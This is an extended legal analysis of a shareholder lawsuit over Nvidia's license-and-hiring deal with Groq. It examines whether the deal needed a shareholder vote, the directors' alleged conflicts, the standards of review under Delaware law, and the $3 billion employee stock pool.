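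The plaintiffs might do better with the statute's reference to goodwill. In its ordinary legal sense, goodwill is the value an established business has beyond its individual assets, such as its reputation and customer loyalty. A chip team that already works well together could arguably be part of that. However, the goodwill in Nvidia's accounts doesn't prove this, because it reflects what Nvidia gained, not what Groq sold.

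The $17 billion may be better evidence. According to Dubin, Nvidia disclosed it as consideration in connection with both the license and the hiring of certain Groq employees. If part of the license fee was for the hiring, Nvidia paid Groq for something involving Groq's staff, probably the release, though the release may not have been worth much.

The engineers matter more in the qualitative half of the Gimbel test, which concerns how a sale affects a company's existence and purpose. Groq could no longer design chips once they had left, and a judge can consider that without treating them as property. This is probably the plaintiffs' strongest use of the hiring, but it helps only if they first show that the license counts as a sale.

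### How much of Groq the deal took

The license fee was so far above Groq's $6.9 billion valuation from three months earlier that it is hard to call the license a minor part of the company. But the fee doesn't show what share of its assets Groq parted with, because the technology may have been worth more to Nvidia than to Groq.

Strine compared the prices that buyers would pay for different parts of Hollinger International. One could similarly compare the $17 billion with the value of the business that remained at Groq. Groq LLC's $3.5 billion valuation in August 2026 included about $1 billion that investors had put in since June, which leaves about $2.5 billion for the business. The technology and team that Nvidia paid for would then make up 87% of the combined value, well above the figures in Katz and Hollinger.

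The defendants would object that this calculation treats the technology as gone when Groq still owns it. They could instead compare Groq's value before and after the deal. Excluding the $750 million it had just raised, Groq was worth about $6.15 billion in September 2025. If the equivalent figure was $2.5 billion eleven months later, the loss was about 59%, close to the share that the court in Hollinger allowed to be sold without a vote.

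Both calculations are very rough. Prices of AI companies can change a lot in a year, and the August investors may have paid more because Nvidia was joining them. But the gap between 87% and 59% shows that the result depends heavily on whether a judge measures what Nvidia paid for or what Groq lost.

Revenue is the figure that most helps the defendants. Groq kept GroqCloud and all its customer contracts, so by the measure judges used in Gimbel and Katz, it gave up almost none of its revenue at closing. But investors in a young chip company mostly pay for future products, and Groq could have sold every design it had and still collected money from existing customers for a while.

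The plaintiffs have a stronger case on the qualitative half of the test. Groq had been designing chips since 2016, but within months of the deal it had given that up and was planning to buy Nvidia's racks. That seems a bigger change than Plant Industries' plan to switch from steel drums to plastic ones. The defendants can point out that GroqCloud was already operating before the deal, whereas the plastic-drum business was only a proposal. They can also argue that Groq's purpose was always to sell access to fast inference and that the chip was a means to do so.

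The plaintiffs have a good argument that the deal affected substantially all of Groq, provided that the license was a sale. Judges usually need a lot of facts to apply the Gimbel test, which helps plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss. But whether the license was a sale is a legal question that Vice Chancellor Will might answer from the contract alone.

### Form and substance

The defendants' strongest authority is a 1963 decision about Arco Electronics. Arco agreed to sell all its assets to Loral for 283,000 Loral shares, then dissolve and give those shares to its own shareholders. The result was the same as a merger, except that a merger would have given dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair price for their shares.

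In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc.* (1963), a shareholder sued, calling a sale of assets a merger in disguise. Chief Justice Southerland agreed that the sale had the same result as a merger but upheld it. He reasoned that the merger and sale-of-assets statutes were of "equal dignity", so a company could choose either and had to follow only that statute's rules. Lawyers call this the doctrine of independent legal significance. A casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, describes Delaware's position as still good law.

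Groq's directors can make a similar argument. Delaware law lets a board license technology and settle or release claims, and lets employees change jobs. If each step was lawful, the directors didn't have to follow the rules for a sale just because the combined result resembled one. Hariton also hurts the plaintiffs' argument about combining steps. The shareholder in that case seems to have conceded that the sale and the dissolution would have been legal if Arco had done them separately, and Southerland thought this showed that the whole case was weak.

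But Arco's shareholders had voted, with holders of about 80% of the stock taking part and all voting in favor. Everyone agreed that Arco had fully complied with Section 271. Southerland distinguished two older cases because the companies in them had disregarded the rules on sales of assets. Hariton lets a board choose between two routes that both involve a shareholder vote, but it doesn't decide whether a board can reach much the same result by a route with no vote.

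How the plaintiffs phrase their claim may therefore matter a lot. According to Mogin Law's summary, they ask the court to apply shareholder protections whenever "a differently labeled transaction produces the same practical result." A claim that broad conflicts with Hariton, where the shareholder lost even though the practical result was the same. A narrower claim would be that this license, together with the release and the hiring, was itself a sale of assets under Section 271. A judge could accept that without departing from Hariton, because the dispute would be over what one statute means.

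The Hollinger case gives some support for looking at a deal's substance under Section 271. Hollinger International argued that it wasn't selling anything, because the Telegraph group belonged to a subsidiary six levels down. Strine did not rule on this argument, but he was plainly uncomfortable with it. He wrote that the company's reading would let a board sell all its businesses through subsidiaries without a vote, making the statute "an easily side-stepped gesture". He also noted that the parent company had negotiated and guaranteed the contract.

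The legislature later closed that gap by amending Section 271 to count a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as the parent's own. The plaintiffs can argue that the amendment shows lawmakers don't want companies to avoid the vote. The defendants can reply that lawmakers are able to amend the statute to stop a workaround, and have not added licenses to the transactions that require a vote. The defendants' argument is slightly stronger because judges are wary of adding words to a statute, but reverse acquihires of this size are recent and the legislature has had little time to respond.

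The opinion columnist Matt Levine, quoted in the National Law Review, also thinks the Nvidia deal looks in substance like a merger arranged to avoid the usual requirements, but he doubts that shareholders lost money by it. This combination of views is fairly common, and it suggests that the plaintiffs may show that the deal was in effect a merger but still struggle to show that the missing vote cost them money.

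The plaintiffs correctly concede that "no Delaware decision has directly answered" their question. The older cases concern open sales of businesses or a choice between statutes, and none deals with a nonexclusive license combined with a mass hiring. Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reports that the case could become the first legal test of an acquihire.

Conceding that the claim is novel hurts the plaintiffs less than it might seem. Lawyers have to be candid with a court about the state of the law, and the novelty may make a judge want to see the contract and the board's papers before deciding. But the concession helps the directors answer any accusation that they broke the law on purpose. If no court had ever required a vote on such a deal, directors who followed their lawyers' advice can more easily argue that they acted in good faith.

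Delaware courts can also find that directors breached their duty by doing something the statute allows. In the best-known example, Schnell v. Chris-Craft (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court stopped a board from moving up a shareholder meeting to hinder its opponents, even though the law allowed the new date. Serebrin and Rubin could therefore lose on Section 271 and still argue that disloyal directors used a lawful structure to keep shareholders out of the decision.

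### The vote that came later

Press accounts of the voting differ. Rutz describes a deal without a stockholder vote. Globes reports that, according to the plaintiffs, shareholders voted on the deal only several months after it was signed. According to Tom's Hardware and Antena 3, the complaint accuses the board of denying a vote to "some" shareholders.

These accounts can all be true. There may have been no vote before closing and then a later one in which only some shareholders took part. Or the largest investors may have signed written consents in December and nobody asked the rest. That would greatly help the defendants, because advance consents from a majority could satisfy Section 271 even if Serebrin and Rubin never heard about them. But no report mentions such consents, and Mogin Law says the plaintiffs allege that there was no advance approval.

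A vote several months later would almost certainly have come after the deal closed. Nvidia recorded the deal, including the $13 billion it paid at closing, in its financial year that ended in late January 2026.

It is unclear what the shareholders voted on. Groq may have asked them to approve the Nvidia deal after the fact, or to approve converting Groq Inc. into Groq LLC, which needed its own shareholder approval. Globes writes that they voted on the Nvidia deal, but a newspaper could easily confuse the two, especially if Groq put both into one package. A vote on the conversion alone would not authorize the license.

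Even a vote on the license would not fit the wording of Section 271, which allows a sale "when and as authorized" by shareholders. But Delaware law has ways to repair a missing approval. In Michelson v. Duncan (1979), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders can cure some acts that exceeded the directors' authority. Section 204 of the corporation law also lets a company ratify a defective act, with effect from the original date. The board must identify the act and explain what was wrong with its authorization, and shareholders must vote if the act originally needed their vote. Groq has not announced any such step, which would have been awkward for the board because it maintains that no vote was necessary.

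The late vote could matter more to the fiduciary claims. In Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings (2015), shareholders challenged the sale of a finance company to the investment firm that managed it. Delaware's Supreme Court held that when a majority of disinterested shareholders approve a deal in a fully informed and uncoerced vote, the business judgment rule protects the directors, unless a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. After such a vote, plaintiffs have little chance of winning unless they show that no reasonable person would have agreed to the deal, which is not a plausible argument against a deal with a $17 billion license fee.

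Groq's vote would have had to meet conditions beyond the ordinary majority that Section 271 requires. If Ross and the affiliated funds had the conflicts that the plaintiffs allege, their votes would not have counted toward the disinterested majority. Shareholders would also have needed to know the important facts, including what Ross and Madra had discussed with Nvidia about their own jobs and what rights the funds were getting in Groq LLC.

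Coercion is probably the biggest difficulty. The shareholders in Corwin voted before the closing, so by voting no they could have kept the company as it was. By the time Groq's shareholders voted, Nvidia had the license and most of the engineers, and rejecting the deal would not have brought the engineers back. In Sciabacucchi v. Liberty Broadband (2017), the Court of Chancery refused to give a vote this protective effect because the company had tied the disputed terms to other deals that shareholders wanted. If Groq's shareholders had to vote yes to receive their share of the license fee, the same objection would be very strong. It is not known whether Groq set such a condition.

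The defendants may also rely on a March 2025 change to Section 144 of the corporation law, which protects some deals in which directors or officers have a personal interest. A deal can qualify through an informed, uncoerced vote of disinterested shareholders, even if the vote ratifies the deal afterwards. This makes the timing less of a problem for Groq than it would be under Corwin, but the questions about information and coercion remain. Neither rule would defeat the Section 271 claim, which concerns the board's power to sell rather than its loyalty.

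### What Groq's charter might add

A company's charter can give shareholders more voting rights than the statute does. In its 2022 Stream TV decision, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a charter that required a separate vote of one class of shareholders on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's "assets or intellectual property". Both phrases are broader than Section 271. If Groq's charter contained that wording, the plaintiffs could much more easily argue that the license needed a vote.

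None of the published accounts of the lawsuit quotes Groq's charter or mentions a claim under it. Venture-backed startups often adapt the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, an American industry group. That model gives preferred shareholders a say over a "deemed liquidation event", a deal that triggers the same payments to investors as winding up the company would. The model's definition of such an event includes an exclusive license of substantially all of a company's assets.

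If Groq used that wording, calling the license nonexclusive may have had a purpose beyond antitrust law. The defendants could argue that the license fell outside the definition, which mentions only exclusive licenses. The plaintiffs could reply that the model also covers any "other disposition" of the assets, and that the deal qualified because it ended Groq's chip design.

A separate vote for preferred shareholders would probably not have helped Serebrin and Rubin directly. As former employees, they most likely held common stock, and the preferred shareholders included the affiliated funds, which had apparently supported the deal. The liquidation clause could matter more, because it would have required the board to distribute the money according to the charter's rules instead of at its own discretion.

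## The negotiations, the alleged conflicts and the missing search for other buyers

Even if Groq's board could license the technology without a shareholder vote, the directors still owed shareholders a fiduciary duty when they agreed to the terms. The plaintiffs object mainly to Ross and Madra's job talks with Nvidia, to the affiliated funds' warrants, financing rights and seats in Groq LLC, and to the lack of an auction or an independent committee. According to Mogin Law's summary in the National Law Review, they also claim that the funds kept control of the company and that the board obtained no fairness opinion (an investment bank's letter stating that a price is fair to shareholders).

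Delaware law doesn't require an auction, an independent committee or a fairness opinion. Their absence would matter a lot if a judge reviewed the deal strictly, but very little under the business judgment rule. Which standard applies depends mostly on how many directors had a conflict of interest.

### Three weeks in December

Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from Ross. *We Almost Didn't Do It*, a Forbes article (Liu, 2026), reports that he went to Huang last winter with a proposal for making the two companies' technology work together. In an interview summarized in *Jonathan Ross on Groq* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), Ross said that Groq wanted to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's graphics processors and that Huang countered with a partnership. The AI Corner, another summary of a Ross interview, reports that the deal did not exist three weeks before the money reached Groq's bank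 account, which would put its beginning in early December 2025.

In a slightly different account from CNBC's sources, which Hindustan Times' *Nvidia is said to buy AI chip startup Groq for $20 bn* repeats, Nvidia approached Groq, which was not trying to sell itself. Both accounts could be true if Ross came to Nvidia as a customer and Nvidia then proposed a much bigger deal. Alex Davis of Disruptive also said the deal "came together quickly."

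This history is fairly favorable to Ross, since he was probably not looking for a new job if he wanted to buy 100,000 processors. It is less favorable to the board, because Groq had not prepared for a sale, apparently had no competing offer, and had about three weeks to decide on a deal worth far more than the company had been worth in September.

The defendants may say the company couldn't wait. Liu describes the deal as coming at a "precarious moment for Groq", and Podcast Alpha recounts that about two years earlier the company had been three weeks from running out of money and its engineers had cut their salaries to $50,000. Directors who remembered that might reasonably have preferred certain cash to a long auction. But Groq had raised $750 million three months before the deal, so it is hard to believe that it needed Nvidia's money by Christmas.

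A better explanation for the hurry would be that Nvidia insisted on it. Buyers often set short deadlines to prevent an auction, and a board that risks losing a very good offer has a real reason not to look for other buyers. There is no public evidence that Nvidia set such a deadline.

### Ross, Madra and their next employer

An executive who negotiates a deal and a job with the same company can gain by getting less for shareholders. Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $1 billion in total on a company whose chief executive owns 5% of the shares. If the buyer moves $10 million from the purchase price to the chief executive's pay, the chief executive gains $10 million as an employee and loses $500,000 as a shareholder, while the other shareholders lose $9.5 million.

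The plaintiffs say something like this happened at Groq. According to Globes, they claim that Nvidia offered Ross and Madra jobs during the negotiations. The complaint, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that Ross and other top employees could accept a discount on their shares and "be paid separately for following the technology to Nvidia." The separate pay came from the stock pool.

Buyers of technology companies nearly always want to keep some of the managers, so job talks alone prove little. A careful board usually bars executives from discussing their own pay until the two sides agree on a price, or puts an independent director in charge of the negotiations. If Groq's board did either, the plaintiffs' account of the negotiations would look much weaker.

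Delaware's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in City of Fort Myers v. Haley (2020). The chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson negotiated its merger with the insurance broker Willis. According to the complaint, he did not tell his board about a proposal to pay him much more at the combined company. The court let the suit continue because directors would have wanted to know about the proposal while he was negotiating on their behalf.

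Groq's directors must have known that Ross and Madra were leaving, because Groq announced it on the day of the deal. The plaintiffs would have to show that the two executives hid something more specific, such as the size of Nvidia's offers or how early the job talks began. If the other directors knew all of this and approved the deal anyway, the case depends more on whether those directors were independent.

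### Who sat on the board

No press report gives a full list of Groq's directors in December 2025. When Groq (2024) announced a new director in February 2024, the board had five. An undated leadership page that was on Groq's website in June 2025 lists four. Groq's June 2026 funding announcement mentions two others. The table combines these sources with the conflicts that the plaintiffs allege. For people from the affiliated funds, the last column gives what the plaintiffs say about the fund, since press coverage of the complaint doesn't mention them individually.

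| Director | Position | Known to be on the board | Alleged conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Ross | Groq's founder and chief executive | February 2024, June 2025 | Discussed his own job and pay with Nvidia |
| Samir Menon | Managing director at BlackRock | June 2025 | BlackRock's benefits |
| Jay Zaveri | Social Capital | February 2024 | Social Capital's benefits |
| Alex Davis | Head of Disruptive | June 2026, as chairman | Disruptive's benefits |
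| John Yetimoglu | Founder of Infinitum | June 2026 | Infinitum's benefits |
| Youngme Moon | Harvard Business School professor | February 2024, June 2025 | None reported |
| Andy Rappaport | Investor, Skyline Public Works | February 2024, June 2025 | None reported |
| Ford Tamer | Francisco Partners | February 2024 | None reported |

The leadership page lists Madra as president and chief operating officer, but not as a director. Although his job talks could still taint the negotiations, a judge would not include him when counting the directors who had conflicts.

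According to Antena 3, the plaintiffs say all four affiliated funds had representatives on the board. Public documents confirm this only for BlackRock in the year of the deal. Social Capital's Zaveri was no longer listed by June 2025, though the fund could have sent someone else later. The claim is most doubtful for Disruptive. A March profile in Brunswick Review (2026) describes Davis as uninterested in the board seats that investors of his size usually want. He was Groq's chairman three months later, but he may well have joined the board after the deal, when the company needed new leadership.

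The plaintiffs probably have better information than this. They filed their complaint under seal, which suggests that some of it draws on confidential company documents, and a board list is easy to get right. But a fund can have "representatives" who observe meetings without voting.

The funds' interests were also not obviously opposed to those of other shareholders. Disruptive had invested nearly $350 million in Groq by September 2025, according to AAP's *Groq Raises $750 Million as Inference Demand Surges*, so it had a strong reason to want a high license fee. Delaware judges give weight to this kind of alignment. In the Synthes litigation (2012), the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against a controlling shareholder who had sold his company on the same terms as the other shareholders, because none of them had more to lose from a low price than he did.

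The plaintiffs would answer that the terms were not the same, since the funds kept a stake in Groq LLC that others lost. That could have affected the funds' choice of structure more than it affected the size of the fee. An outright sale would have ended everyone's investment at once, while a license left a company in which some investors could stay.

If the funds secured these benefits before Christmas Eve, their directors had a personal reason to favor the license when they voted on it. If the funds secured them only in 2026, the conflict affects the buyout but not the Nvidia deal. Globes dates the benefits to the time of the negotiations, but the National Law Review doesn't date them.

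One of the benefits, a part in the $650 million funding round, may also have been less exclusive than it sounds. Noqta (2026), citing Axios, reported that Groq offered the round to its existing investors in proportion to their holdings, and that Disruptive and Infinitum were ready to buy any shares the others didn't take. Groq's announcement also mentions investors who "elected to reinvest". But startups usually give larger investors the right to take part in new rounds by contract, and it isn't known whether Groq made the same offer to former employees with common stock.

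### How a judge chooses the standard

A Delaware judge starts with the business judgment rule, which puts the burden on the plaintiffs. Under it, the Groq suit would almost certainly fail, because the board's decision needs only a rational business purpose, and taking $17 billion for a license is plainly rational.

If the directors were selling control of the company, the judge applies enhanced scrutiny, also known as Revlon review. The directors then have to show that they informed themselves properly and acted reasonably to get the best value available, though not that they made the perfect choice.

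Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, the defendants have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The leading case, Weinberger v. UOP (1983), involves Signal, the conglomerate from the Gimbel case. After selling its oil business, Signal bought just over half of UOP, another industrial company, and later decided to buy the rest at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to study the purchase. They concluded that Signal would do well to buy at any price up to $24, but they didn't share the study with UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was unfair to UOP's minority shareholders.

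In Weinberger, the court said that judges should consider when the deal took place, who started it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, and how directors and shareholders approved it. Almost all of the plaintiffs' allegations about Groq's process concern these factors. The court added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had formed an independent committee to negotiate with Signal. Corporate lawyers have recommended such committees ever since, which makes the alleged lack of one at Groq more noticeable.

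To get entire fairness review, the plaintiffs must normally show that the board lacked a majority of independent and disinterested directors. One director's conflict can be enough if that director dominates the others or hides an important interest from them, so it matters what Ross told the board.

The Trados litigation (2013) shows how this works at a startup. Trados, a translation-software company, had sold itself for $60 million. Its venture investors received most of the money through their preferred stock, its managers shared a bonus of about $8 million, and common shareholders got nothing. Vice Chancellor Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts, through either the bonus or the funds they worked for, so the directors had to prove entire fairness. He thought the process had been unfair to common shareholders, but the directors won because they proved that the common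 stock had been worthless before the sale.

Groq's common stock was worth a great deal, so the defendants can't make the same argument. But Trados is good authority for treating a fund's employee as conflicted when the fund's interests differ from those of common shareholders. It also shows that directors who ran a poor process can escape liability if the price was fair.

Even under entire fairness, a judge considers each director separately if the charter shields directors from damages for carelessness, as most charters do. The law firm Reed Smith describes a recent Chancery ruling in which a $700 million suit failed against directors with this protection because the plaintiff had accused them as a group. Moon and Rappaport, who have no known personal conflict, could get out of the case on this ground even if it continues against Ross.

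### The 2025 amendments

Delaware's legislature rewrote Section 144 through Senate Bill 21, nine months before the Nvidia deal. The law firm Potter Anderson calls the bill the most consequential event of the year for Delaware corporate law. If a deal meets certain conditions, courts can no longer award damages or other remedies against directors or officers because of their conflicts.

Apart from the shareholder vote, Section 144 offers two ways to qualify. One is to prove that the deal was fair, which saves the defendants little effort. The other is for a majority of the disinterested directors to approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. They must know the important facts about the deal and the conflicts, including who took part in the negotiations. If more than half of the board has conflicts, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal.

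Shareholders challenged the law in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group, a case about a deal between a power company and its controlling shareholder. They argued that the legislature couldn't take away the Court of Chancery's traditional power to give remedies for disloyalty, and that it couldn't apply the new rules to earlier deals. Vice Chancellor Will, who now has the Groq case, sent these questions to the Delaware Supreme Court, which upheld the law on February 27, 2026. Serebrin and Rubin therefore can't expect to defeat the Section 144 defense on constitutional grounds, and the dispute over earlier deals doesn't affect them.

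Whether Groq's directors can use the protection depends on who was on the board. The possibilities below assume that Moon and Rappaport were still directors and had no conflicts.

| Board at signing | Directors with conflicts | Independent majority? | Does Section 144 require a committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, Menon, Moon and Rappaport, with the funds' benefits already agreed | 2 of 4 | No | No |
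| The same four plus directors from Disruptive, Infinitum and Social Capital, with the benefits already agreed | 5 of 7 | No | Yes |
| Either board, with the benefits agreed only later | Ross alone | Yes | No |

The four-person board in the top row is split two and two. Under the older rules, it would have had no independent majority, so the directors would have had to prove entire fairness. The new Section 144 requires a committee only if more than half of the directors have conflicts. Moon and Rappaport could therefore have protected the deal if both voted for it, knew what Ross and BlackRock stood to gain, and were not grossly negligent.

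If five of the seven directors were conflicted, the lack of a committee would rule out this route. The plaintiffs' claim that all four funds had people on the board may therefore be one of the most valuable in the complaint, and it should be among the easiest to check.

The amendments help large public companies more than they help Groq. For a company listed on a stock exchange, Section 144 creates a strong presumption that directors who meet the exchange's independence rules are disinterested. Groq was private, so the defendants don't get that presumption. The condition about gross negligence also lets the plaintiffs raise the three-week timetable and the missing fairness opinion again.

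### Whether the directors were selling control

The plaintiffs have another argument against applying the business judgment rule, and it doesn't depend on any director having a conflict. They say the Nvidia deal and the buyout triggered Revlon duties, so the board should have sought the best value reasonably available.

The duty comes from a takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. In 1985 its board was resisting a hostile bid from Pantry Pride and preferred a buyout by the investment firm Forstmann Little. The board gave Forstmann an option to buy two of Revlon's divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. The option would have made it pointless for Pantry Pride to keep bidding. The Delaware Supreme Court blocked it in 1986. The court held that once Revlon's breakup was inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers" whose job was to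 get shareholders the best price.

Paramount v. QVC (1994) shows why control matters. Paramount, a film company, had agreed to merge with Viacom, which Sumner Redstone controlled. Paramount's shares were widely held, but after the merger its shareholders would have been a minority in a company that Redstone could run as he liked. A buyer normally pays extra for that power. The court reasoned that Paramount's shareholders could sell control only once, so their directors had to get a good price for it. The directors failed to do so when they dismissed a rival offer from QVC worth over $1 billion more.

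The defendants have a simple answer to QVC, which is that Nvidia bought no shares in Groq and got no right to choose its directors. Immediately after the deal, the same people owned the company in the same proportions and could in theory still sell control to someone else. In an earlier case, Paramount v. Time (1990), the court did not impose Revlon duties on Time's directors when Time merged with Warner, partly because control stayed with a large and changing body of public shareholders. A license even more clearly leaves control with the existing shareholders.

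The plaintiffs can argue that the decision in QVC depended on shareholders losing their last chance at a premium, and that Groq's shareholders lost theirs. The shareholders still owned their Groq shares, but no later buyer could pay them a premium for the chip business once Nvidia had the technology and the engineers. The plaintiffs can also rely on the part of Revlon about breakups, since the deal split Groq's chip design from its cloud service and Groq later paid out the proceeds.

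This argument is stronger under Revlon than under Section 271, because a judge doesn't have to fit the license into the words of a statute. Judges created the Revlon duty by applying directors' general duty of loyalty and care, so they have more freedom to look at the substance of a deal. The doctrine of independent legal significance doesn't prevent this, because it determines which statute's formalities a company must follow, not whether its directors behaved properly.

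Even so, applying Revlon to a nonexclusive license would extend the doctrine. Companies sell divisions and license important patents all the time, and judges have been careful not to require an auction each time. The plaintiffs' chances would improve greatly if board papers from December showed that the directors already planned to pay out the money and buy out small shareholders, because the license would then look like the first half of a cash sale of Groq. If the directors expected the company to carry on as before, the Revlon claim against the Nvidia deal is probably weak, although the buyout might still trigger Revlon duties.

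### How hard a board has to look

Revlon duties, where they apply, don't always require an auction. Groq's directors will probably cite Lyondell v. Ryan (2009) first. In July 2007 Lyondell Chemical's board approved a cash sale of the company to Basell for about $13 billion. The directors had considered the offer for less than a week, met for about seven hours in total and contacted no other buyers. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that Revlon doesn't require any particular set of steps. Because Lyondell's charter protected the directors from damages for carelessness, the shareholder had to show bad faith, meaning that the directors had knowingly and completely failed to do their job.

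Three weeks seems long by comparison. But all of Lyondell's directors except the chief executive were independent, and the sale didn't close until the end of the year, after a shareholder vote. Other chemical companies had those months to make a higher offer, but none did.

In C&J Energy Services v. Miami (2014), a Chancery judge had ordered an oilfield services company to spend 30 days looking for other buyers before it completed a merger. The Supreme Court reversed the order. It accepted a passive market check, in which a board announces a deal and leaves enough time for higher bidders to come forward. C&J's shareholders could also vote the merger down.

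Groq's directors don't seem to have had even a passive market check. The deal closed on the day Groq announced it, so AMD or Google could not have responded with a better offer. It could close that quickly because it was not structured as a purchase of Groq, which would normally have required an antitrust filing with a 30-day waiting period and a shareholder vote. Either would have given other companies time to react.

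Under Barkan v. Amsted Industries (1989), directors can also skip a market check if they already have reliable evidence that the price is fair. Groq's directors had the valuation that professional investors had just set in the September funding round. They may also have known from the talks with OpenAI and others how much interest there was in Groq's chips. That is decent evidence that a price so far above the September valuation was fair. A fairness opinion would have strengthened it and would have cost very little for a deal of this size.

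It is also unclear who else could have bought the company. Nvidia had $60.6 billion in cash at the end of October 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, and few others could have paid $17 billion for a startup. Several of those that could, such as Google and Amazon, already designed their own AI chips. However, Fortune (2026) reported in January that rival chip startups suddenly looked far more valuable. Some of the demand for them may have existed in December, but much of it was probably a reaction to Nvidia's deal, so Groq's board could hardly have used it to negotiate better terms.

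### The 36 parties

Groq looked for buyers after the deal, but according to the complaint, none of the 36 parties it contacted made a compelling offer. The National Law Review's summary doesn't identify the parties or explain whether Groq offered them the whole company, the cloud business or only a chance to invest.

The plaintiffs can use the search to show that the board could contact dozens of potential buyers but did so too late. By then Nvidia had a license that no new owner could cancel, and most of the chip designers worked for Nvidia. A company that wanted to compete with Nvidia in inference had much less reason to buy Groq than a few weeks or months earlier. On this view, the lack of offers shows how much the deal had weakened the company.

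The defendants can argue that 36 parties had the chance to buy Groq's patents and cloud service, and that their lack of interest shows Nvidia never had a rival bidder. They can also present the search as a sign of good faith, because directors who wanted to keep the remaining business for their friends would have had no reason to offer it to outsiders.

The plaintiffs' reading is more convincing on the market check. A search in 2026 can't show what AMD, Intel or a large cloud company would have paid in December 2025 for the technology and the team together, and it is only weak evidence that they would have paid less than Nvidia.

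But the plaintiffs also want to show that the remaining company was worth much more than minority shareholders received in the buyout, and the lack of interest from 36 parties suggests it wasn't. The defendants have a similar problem. Groq (2026) announced in August that a round led by Disruptive, an insider fund, valued the company at $3.5 billion, which is odd if nobody wanted the business at a good price.

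### The price

The defendants' best evidence is how much Nvidia paid. Including the stock pool, the deal came to nearly three times Groq's September valuation of $6.9 billion. The license fee alone, which is the better measure for shareholders, was 146% above that valuation. By comparison, Lyondell's shareholders received 45% more than the market price before news of the buyer's interest. Groq also kept its cloud business and its cash. Its expected revenue for 2025 was $500 million, so the fee equaled about 34 years of revenue at that rate. The plaintiffs would need a persuasive expert to convince a judge that the license was worth much more than the fee in December 2025.

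A startup's valuation is a less reliable starting point than a stock price, though. It is the price a few investors negotiated for the newest preferred shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. Valuations can also go out of date quickly. Groq's rose 146%, from $2.8 billion in August 2024 to $6.9 billion thirteen months later. The Nvidia deal came only three months after that, but an old valuation in a booming industry makes almost any later offer look generous.

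A large premium also doesn't prove that directors did their job. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the directors of the railcar company Trans Union approved a sale at $55 a share, about 48% above the market price, after a two-hour meeting and without seriously studying the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and said that a premium alone was not an adequate basis for the decision. The legislature then allowed companies to protect directors from damages for carelessness, so Groq's directors are unlikely to owe damages for a similar mistake. The court's reasoning about premiums still helps the plaintiffs, especially on gross negligence under Section 144.

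The plaintiffs also argue that the payout ignored the future potential of Groq's technology and the extra value it would have in Nvidia's hands, according to Antena 3. Sellers have no automatic right to a share of that extra value and have to bargain for it. A company can usually bargain harder if it has a second bidder, or a negotiator who isn't about to join the buyer. Nvidia's largest previous acquisition had cost about $7 billion, so it clearly wanted Groq's technology very much. It is unknown whether Nvidia would have paid $18 billion or $20 billion for the license.

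A recent case shows that shareholders can win even after a sale at a high premium. The private equity firm Vista bought the software company Mindbody in 2019 for $36.50 a share, 68% above the market price. Chancellor McCormick found in 2023 that Mindbody's chief executive had tilted the sale process in Vista's favor, partly because he hoped to gain from working with Vista, and that Vista would have paid $1 more per share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the chief executive in 2024. The same percentage increase in Groq's license fee would have been roughly $470 million.

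## The $3 billion of Nvidia stock for employees who moved

To get damages over the size of the license fee, the plaintiffs would have to show that Nvidia would have paid more if Groq had bargained harder. Nvidia did commit the money in the stock pool, but to the employees who moved. The plaintiffs say that at least part of it was payment for the company and belonged to all shareholders.

### Paying for a team

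The plaintiffs distinguish between paying engineers for their work and paying for what the National Law Review calls "Groq's functioning technical organization". Groq's engineers had worked together for years on salaries funded by Groq's investors, whereas a company that hires 200 chip designers one at a time gets skilled people who have never worked together. The plaintiffs argue that if Nvidia paid extra to get the team intact, the extra should have gone to Groq.

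In 2020, Nvidia was negotiating to invest $400 million in the robotaxi startup Zoox and exchange technology licenses with it. *Wei v. Levinson* (McCormick, 2025) quotes an email Jensen Huang sent at the time, in which he wrote that he didn't know how to solve the problem of "getting the teams to really work together" and expected both companies to go back to working independently after the investment. Hiring the other company's engineers solves that problem. One email about a different startup is weak evidence, but it makes it more plausible that Nvidia cared about getting Groq's whole team along with the license.

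The stock pool was not necessarily the payment for the team. Nvidia recorded part of the license fee as goodwill, mostly for Groq's workforce and future work on the technology. The defendants can therefore argue that Nvidia already paid Groq for the team through the license fee, and that shareholders received that money. The plaintiffs would have to show that the pool was an additional payment for the team.

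Nvidia left the pool out of the purchase price. Under American accounting rules, stock that employees forfeit if they quit generally counts as pay for future work. This helps the defendants a little, but the rule depends on the forfeiture condition, not the buyer's reason for offering the stock. If a buyer moved part of the price into forfeitable employee stock, its accountants would still have to count it as pay.

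### How a discount on shares can leave an insider better off

The complaint, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, says that Ross and other top employees could "take a discount on those shares and be paid separately" for moving to Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia was willing to spend $20 billion in total and an executive owned 1% of Groq. If Nvidia had paid the whole amount to Groq, the executive's shares would have brought in $200 million. With $3 billion moved into the pool, they would bring in $170 million, a $30 million discount. If the executive also got $100 million of Nvidia stock from the pool, they would be $70 million ahead. Another shareholder with 1% who got nothing from the pool would be $30 million behind.

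More generally, anyone whose share of the pool was larger than their share of Groq gained from the split. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the pool Ross or Madra received, or how many shares they owned. A founder with a very large stake and a modest award could have lost money on the split.

The affiliated funds are a problem for this theory because funds don't become Nvidia employees, so they took the discount without the separate pay. Moving $3 billion out of the fee would have cost a fund $30 million for every 1% of Groq it owned. The plaintiffs can answer that the funds got warrants and other rights in Groq LLC instead, but they would need to show that those benefits were worth enough to make up for the loss.

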